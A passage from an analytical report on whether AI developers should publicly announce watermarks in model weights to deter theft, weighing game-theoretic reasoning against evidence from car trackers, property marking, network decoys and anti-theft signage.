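The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that even this limited regime would cost about $35 million over 2026–2031, if Congress provides the funds.

A public list could even weaken deterrence if officials came to treat a listing as punishment enough. Baliga and colleagues show that adding a milder punishment can have this effect, because a government unsure who is guilty may choose it over a harsher one. In their model, adding a punishment at least as harsh as the existing ones never weakens deterrence.

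### When the mark is missing

A court that knows a developer marks its models will ask why a suspect copy has no mark. Baliga and colleagues describe a similar problem in cyberwarfare. The US punishes some attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers, then learns of a piece of code that only North Korea uses. It can find this code in a quarter of North Korean attacks. When it doesn't find the code, a false alarm now looks more likely, so the US becomes less willing to punish. In their example, the probability of an attack rises from one in four to one in three.

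Suppose that a fingerprint makes a court 80% sure that a model is stolen, and that the announced mark would survive blind removal 60% of the time. If the owner then looks for the mark and doesn't find it, the court should be only

*0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2) = 62%*

sure. A thief who removes the mark thus escapes the keyed evidence and weakens the fingerprint evidence too. With a public scheme, where the mark survives only 20% of the time, its absence means less and the court would still be 76% sure. An owner who wants to use both kinds of evidence should be ready to show how often its mark survives an attack.

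### Is weight theft close to zero-sum?

Guo and colleagues found that secrecy works best when one side's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the security games used in practice aren't zero-sum. An attacker also cares about things that may hardly affect the defender, such as the cost of mounting the attack.

Weight theft looks far from zero-sum while the thief is still deciding. If the stolen model is recognized, both sides lose, since the thief is punished and someone else still has the developer's weights. The developer doesn't receive what the thief spends on removing the watermark or loses to prison and frozen assets. Some of the thief's sales also take nothing from the developer, because some of those customers might never have bought the original.

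Governments may see theft as closer to a zero-sum contest. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* argues that the real reason to act against distillation is national security, because advanced models increasingly resemble weapons and it is bad for the United States if China has better ones. On that view, a rival state's gain from stolen weights is largely the victim's loss, which strengthens the case for secrecy. But such a state can also hide its copy, and at an exposure of 0.02 neither secrecy nor disclosure has much effect on its decision to steal.

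After a theft, the conflict between the developer and any thief is close to zero-sum, because anything that makes the mark easier to read helps the developer and hurts the thief. The developer therefore benefits from commitment before the theft and from secrecy after it. It can get some of both benefits by announcing that its weights carry a mark and what it will do to anyone caught with a copy, since both facts bear on the decision to steal, while hiding details that would only help a thief remove the mark.

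So the theory predicts that a public watermark deters theft better than a secret one, if "public" means that thieves know the watermark exists and expect a response. Whether publishing the scheme as well would deter more theft depends on how much the scheme helps a thief, and researchers have barely measured that for the marks best suited to stolen weights.

### Where the standard game does not fit

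Security games mostly model how to spread scarce guards over many targets. A developer has one main asset and can mark every copy of it, so the mathematics of coverage is of little use here. The thief's other targets belong to other developers. If one developer announces a mark and its rival stays silent, the thief in the model faces a burden of 180 at the first and 45 at the second, and steals from the second. Part of the first developer's gain therefore comes from shifting the theft to its rival.

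In the standard game, covering a target also reduces the harm when an attack comes. A guard may stop a bomber, but a watermark leaves the thief with a working copy. The watermark may later help the developer recover damages or find the leak, but that benefit may be small compared with the loss of the weights. A watermark is therefore a poor substitute for ordinary security if deterrence fails.

The model also allows only one theft. A thief might come back for each new version, and one already under sanctions has less to lose. If the remaining penalty is 200 instead of 500, the burden under presence falls from 180 to 90 and the next theft becomes worthwhile. The owner may also have to reveal a key to prove the first theft, which would help the thief with the second if the owner had reused that key.

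Finally, publishing a scheme can change its strength, which these calculations assume is fixed. If outsiders attack a published scheme and its designers repair the weaknesses they find, survival might rise from 20% to the 36% needed for deterrence. Without that outside testing, the developer of a hidden scheme may believe that it survives 60% of blind attacks when the true figure is 20%, and a thief who has seen other untested schemes fail may suspect this. If that thief puts survival below 28%, disclosing only the watermark's presence won't deter them either.

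## Evidence from car tracking, property marking and network decoys

The thief's calculation used invented numbers, and there seems to be no experiment in which a developer told some thieves about a weight watermark but not others. But police forces, car makers and network defenders have long used hidden protective devices, and they have varied widely in how much they tell thieves about them. Their results give a rough check on whether announcements deter theft and where deterred thieves go instead.

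### A tracker in some American cars

LoJack is a radio transmitter the size of a deck of cards, hidden in one of many places in a car. It stays silent until the owner reports a theft, when police in the United States switch it on remotely and follow the signal. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 1997) reports that police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had LoJack, compared with about 60% of all stolen cars. The arrest rate was three times as high, and in Los Angeles the signals led police to break up 53 "chop shops", where thieves strip cars for parts.

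Thieves could know that some cars in an American city carried the tracking device LoJack, but not which ones, because nothing on the outside of a car showed it. Ayres and Levitt (1998) used this fact to measure deterrence in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. A hidden device doesn't make its own car any less likely to be stolen than the car parked next to it, so any fall in theft benefits every owner in the area. LoJack reached Massachusetts in 1986, South Florida in 1988 and ten more markets by the end of 1994, and Ayres and Levitt examined how theft rates changed with its presence.

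After LoJack arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other changes in these cities may have contributed, but other crimes hardly changed, so a general decline in crime is a poor explanation. Ayres and Levitt estimate that every three units installed in a central city prevented one theft a year. Buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit, so too few people bought the device. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more unit was up to 15 times its cost.

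Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) reports in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* that the American estimates imply a 60% fall in theft when 2% of cars have a tracker. A likely reason is that professional thieves steal many cars. At 2% coverage, someone who steals 50 cars has a 64% chance of taking at least one with a tracker, and that car can lead the police to all the others. Someone who steals one model's weights takes the risk only once, so they would expect the same 64% chance only if they believed that about 64% of developers mark their weights.

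American car owners didn't disclose whether they had LoJack, but thieves knew that it existed and could find out how it worked. The only secret part of the system was the device's location in the car, much like the key in a public watermarking scheme. Thieves also had no detector, because the device gives off no signal until someone activates it.

### A tracker in cars that thieves could recognise

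In Mexico, Ford had an exclusive agreement to install LoJack in selected models in four states, at no charge to the buyer. Ford started with the Windstar in Jalisco in 2001 and eventually covered nine models. Its distributors advertised in the local media which models had the device, so a thief could recognise a protected car by its model, even though it carried no sticker.

Gonzalez-Navarro analysed thefts that Mexican insurers recorded from 1999 to 2004, by state, car model and year of sale. Thieves might have moved to other states, so those states couldn't serve as an unaffected comparison group. The study instead compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for local trends. The figures include stolen cars that the police later recovered, so a fall means that thieves took fewer cars, not that the police recovered more.

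| Cars | Thefts a year before LoJack | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| LoJack models in LoJack states | 247 | −119 |
| Other models in LoJack states | 3,873 | −298 (not significant) |
| LoJack models in other states | 42 | +22 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 (not significant) |

The risk of theft for protected cars fell by 48%. About 18% of the prevented thefts (22 of 119) moved to the same models in states without LoJack. The increase was steepest in states within 320 kilometres, where the risk for those models rose by 156%. Thefts did not clearly shift to other models, probably because much of the demand was for parts that fit a particular model.

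The displacement figure leaves out two estimates that are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If the 42 extra thefts of other models in other states were real, more than half of the prevented thefts would have moved. If the drop of 298 thefts in the LoJack states were real, the programme would have protected many cars that didn't have the device.

Thieves seem to have been deterred even when they couldn't be sure a car's tracker was working. Ford paid for the first year of service. Renewing cost owners about $100 a year, and only 60% did so. Thieves couldn't tell from the outside which cars still had service. The risk of theft was 51% lower in the first year and 44% lower in the second. Perhaps thieves didn't know that owners could let the service lapse. If they did know, the result fits the disclosure model, in which an announcement can deter a thief who isn't sure it's true.

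Ford's campaign resembles presence-only disclosure, because it told thieves which cars had the device. In both Mexico and the United States, the device's existence was public and thieves could learn roughly how it worked, but not where it was in the car. Neither study therefore tests complete secrecy or shows what would have happened if thieves had known where to look. Gonzalez-Navarro mentions, however, that thieves can easily disable GPS trackers because their antennas are conspicuous.

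The two countries still allow a comparison between naming the protected cars and leaving thieves to guess. Naming them strongly protected those cars and pushed some theft elsewhere. When thieves had to guess, everyone was protected, but owners had little reason to buy the device.

LoJack's threat was much stronger than a watermark's. According to the company, police recover 90% of the cars within 24 hours, so the thief usually loses the car and may be at home when the police arrive. A watermark sends no signal, so the developer has to find the copy, and finding one copy doesn't take away the others. A car thief also has only hours to find the tracker, whereas a weight thief can work on the model for months, keep an untouched backup and start again if trying to remove the watermark damages the model. Thieves had good reason to fear the announcement that produced the 48% fall, and a watermark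 announcement would probably achieve less.

### Marked property, with and without publicity

A mark on a television resembles a watermark more closely than a tracker does, because it sends no signal and matters only if someone finds the television and checks it for the mark.

The most encouraging study of property marking comes from three villages in South Wales. In November 1983 the police visited almost every home there, handed out marking pens and asked people to write their postcode on their valuables and display a sticker. Laycock (1985) found in *Property Marking* that 72% of the 2,234 households put up the sticker. Reported burglaries fell from 128 in the year before to 74 in the year after. They fell from 91 to 35 in homes with a sticker and rose slightly, from 37 to 39, in the others.

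The marks themselves can have done very little. Only two televisions and two hi-fi units stolen from participants had reportedly been marked, and the police returned no marked goods. Thefts of cash from prepayment fuel meters also fell sharply, although residents could not mark that cash. Laycock concludes that on the estate with the most burglaries, any "burglar beware" label might have worked just as well if burglars believed it.

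Some of the fall in reported burglaries may not have been a fall in real ones. Householders probably committed many of the reported meter thefts themselves, and would have found it harder to blame a burglar after joining a police scheme to prevent burglary. The study also had no comparison area, and households chose whether to take part. Laycock picked an isolated valley with good conditions for success, and the police visited almost every home there, almost certainly including the burglars' homes.

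In Sweden, a similar scheme had no measurable effect. *Operation Identification* (Knutsson, 1984) followed about 3,500 houses near Stockholm for four years, as the share displaying a warning sign rose from 13% to nearly 30%. Burglars were just as likely to break into houses with the sign as into houses without protection, though alarm systems did reduce the risk. In a small set of interviews, most burglars had seen the sign, but nearly half didn't know what it meant, and most said it wouldn't stop them.

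Knutsson argues that burglars will take property-marking signs seriously only if some of them steal marked goods, suffer for it and tell others. Weight watermarks face the same difficulty, since a thief who looks for earlier cases will find very few in which a mark led to a penalty.

Two Danish trials give firmer evidence because they assigned homes at random. Both used a liquid that shows up under ultraviolet light and carries a code unique to each household. In Aarhus, researchers offered free kits to about half of some 6,600 homes burgled in the previous few years. Kyvsgaard (2021), in *Do stickers indicating the use of forensic property marking prevent burglary?*, reports 21% fewer burglaries among the homes offered kits over 15½ months, although only 32% of them put up the stickers.

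The effect was strongest in the first months and then disappeared. The Danish Ministry of Justice's *Burglary prevention* (2018) adds that homes in the group without a visible sticker also had fewer burglaries than the control group. A sticker can't explain that difference, but the offer may have made people more careful about locks and windows.

The second trial, in North Zealand, was designed to separate these explanations. It divided 12,000 homes into three equal groups. One was offered a kit, another received only a letter with burglary prevention advice, and the third received nothing. According to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary from a US research centre on policing, 4.6% of the homes offered a kit were burgled, compared with 4.9% of the control group, which isn't a significant difference. The letter had no effect either, so greater care by residents seems a less likely explanation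 for the Aarhus result.

The null result doesn't rule out a modest effect of the stickers, because only 29% of the homes offered a kit displayed them. If stickers cut burglary by a fifth in those homes, the rate for the whole group would fall only from 4.9% to about 4.6%, which is what the trial found. Burglars hit a smaller share of the homes with stickers (3.7%), but the difference just missed statistical significance. The households that chose to display stickers may also have been more careful in other ways.

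The marks were almost useless to the police. The Danish Ministry of Justice's *Burglary prevention* (2022) gives three reasons: very few of the goods police seized had marks, few households had registered their codes in the database that police check, and police solve few burglaries in any case. A developer would have a similar problem if it embedded a good watermark but nobody tested suspicious models for it.

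Publicity without marking has an equally mixed record. *Summary Table of Previous Publicity Efforts*, from the POP Center, a US centre on policing, lists several failures. In New York, three years of stickers warning against the use of fake coins in parking meters had no effect. In New Jersey, 600 posters and extra patrols failed to reduce car crime. But in an English programme covering 21 areas, burglary fell where there was publicity, and the most effective campaigns came before the protective measures. In a Tennessee department store, general signs against shoplifting reduced theft somewhat, and signs naming the goods often stolen eliminated it, at least during the 20 days of the study.

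All the marking schemes resemble presence-only disclosure in that the sticker tells a burglar only that the property is marked. But the marking methods were public, and a burglar with an ultraviolet lamp could look for an invisible mark, so in that respect they are closer to a public detector. Few burglars seem to have looked, perhaps because they had so little to fear from the marks.

Weight thieves differ from these burglars in ways that could make an announced watermark either more or less of a deterrent. They are more likely to read and understand a developer's announcement, so they should be less confused about what it means. But they are also better able to work out how seldom a mark leads to a penalty, and they can take their time removing it. Someone who has spent months preparing to steal a model's weights also has much more reason to check whether the threat is real than a burglar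 in a hurry, who may move on to the house next door.

### Decoys and warnings on a computer network

Unlike these studies, the Tularosa experiment varied the defence and the announcement independently. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses its results for 123 professional penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and expose weaknesses. Each tester spent a day attacking an identical simulated network of 50 real computers.

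For about half of the testers, the network also contained 50 decoys. These looked like real computers in a network scan, but every attack on them failed. Some testers in each half received a warning that there might be deception on the network, which made four groups of 28 to 35 people. The table gives averages per tester. EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows computers, and the last column counts the alerts that its use against real machines would have set off.

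| Group | Successful exploits reported | EternalBlue alerts |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 1.9 | 0.87 |

The decoys hindered the testers. Those who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successes, set off significantly fewer EternalBlue alerts and sent less traffic to real machines. Six of them copied valuable files from the network, compared with 13 of those who faced no decoys, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

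The evidence on the warning is weaker. Without decoys, the warning seemed to lower the number of reported successes from 8.4 to 4.8, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the warning alone. It also made almost no difference to EternalBlue alerts when there were no decoys. The group given both decoys and the warning set off the fewest alerts, a result of borderline significance. The researchers compared the groups on many measures and left out most of the nonsignificant results, so some borderline findings may be due to chance.

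Testers who received the warning targeted more decoys than those who didn't, an average of 3.42 compared with 1.7, and the difference was significant. They also set off their first decoy alarm sooner, after about 12 minutes instead of 21. They may have gone looking for the deception, and one tester admitted to wasting a lot of time on this. That tester was the only one who correctly identified any decoys, but also mistook several real machines for fakes.

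Some testers saw deception that wasn't there, including one who had been warned but faced no decoys and reported that the network was "filled with deception". *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation* (Senft, 2023) later reanalysed the network traffic and also found that decoys worked better when attackers knew about them, with signs of a lasting effect. The reanalysis supports the original analysis but isn't an independent test, since it uses the same experiment.

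The four groups match a developer's choices unusually closely. Decoys without a warning are like a real watermark that the developer keeps secret, decoys with a warning are like presence-only disclosure, and a warning without decoys is a bluff. But the testers were paid to attack and couldn't decline, so the experiment can show how much the defence hindered an attack but not whether a warning would have prevented one.

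The results also depend on the search alerting the defender, which doesn't happen with watermarks. A tester who searches for decoys on a live network touches them and sets off alarms, whereas a thief searches for a watermark on their own computers, where the developer sees nothing. A thief who can't be sure of having removed everything may still keep working on a clean copy, or distrust it, much as the testers distrusted real machines.

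A smaller study came closer to testing whether attackers would give up. In *‘It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You’*, Reeves and Ashenden (2025) asked ten offensive-security professionals to plan a route through a simulated network, then told them, falsely, that it contained decoys and asked them to plan again. Four couldn't give a specific new route. The other six chose routes that averaged 7.7 steps instead of 6.7, but with so few people the difference wasn't significant.

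One participant said they might "give up and find a softer target". Reeves and Ashenden assume the four who had no new route would do the same, which goes further than their evidence. Someone who can't name a new route in an interview of less than an hour might still pursue the attack, especially with months to plan.

The participants also said that some attackers might assume decoys were rare and carry on despite an announcement, while a sophisticated attacker might buy the same decoy product to learn what it looks like. If a developer named the commercial watermarking tool it used, a thief could likewise buy the tool, mark a model of their own and practise removing the mark.

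### Displacement to developers who announce nothing

Thieves deterred by one developer's public watermark might instead steal weights from a developer that hasn't announced one. In *‘Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You’*, Nettle, Nott and Bateson (2012) found a strong shift in bicycle theft on a university campus. They put up signs with a picture of watching eyes and a warning to thieves at three places where theft was common. Over the next year, thefts fell by 62% there and rose by 65% on the rest of the campus. If both areas had started with the same number of thefts, the total would hardly have changed.

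The signs resemble a presence-only announcement with no hidden device behind it. A bicycle thief can reach an unsigned rack in minutes, while the Mexican car thieves had to go to another state, which may be why a smaller share of the prevented car thefts moved. In South Wales, no displacement appeared. Laycock thinks this was mainly because so many homes had stickers that few attractive houses lacked one. Earlier American marking schemes had fewer participants. Laycock reports that burglaries of participating homes fell by 33% in Seattle and 25% in St Louis, but that cities with such schemes saw no overall reduction.

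The amount of theft that would shift from one AI developer to another depends on how easily one model can replace another. The car thieves wanted particular car models, but a weight thief usually wants a capable AI model and may not care who made it, which makes displacement easier. However, each developer has its own networks, staff and security, so months of preparation against one are of limited use against the next, and an insider can usually steal only from their own employer. A well-funded state might try to steal from several developers anyway, in which case an announcement by one of them wouldn't add to the danger for the others.

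When theft does move to another developer, the harm depends on that developer's model and security. A thief who settles for a weaker model gains less. But if the silent developer has an equally good model and poorer security, the displaced theft may be more likely to succeed than the original one.

Developers could avoid this by acting together. If every frontier developer announced a mark, thieves could not turn to a rival that hadn't announced one. Or an industry body could state how many of its members mark their weights without naming them, as a single developer could do with its models. Thieves would then be in the same position as the American car thieves. If four of five members had marks, the disclosure model suggests that all five would be protected.

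Each member would have some incentive to leave the marking to the others, as car owners did with LoJack, because buyers received little of the benefit. The incentive should be weaker here because marking is cheap. The body would also have to keep secret which members had marks, although those four would gain by identifying themselves.
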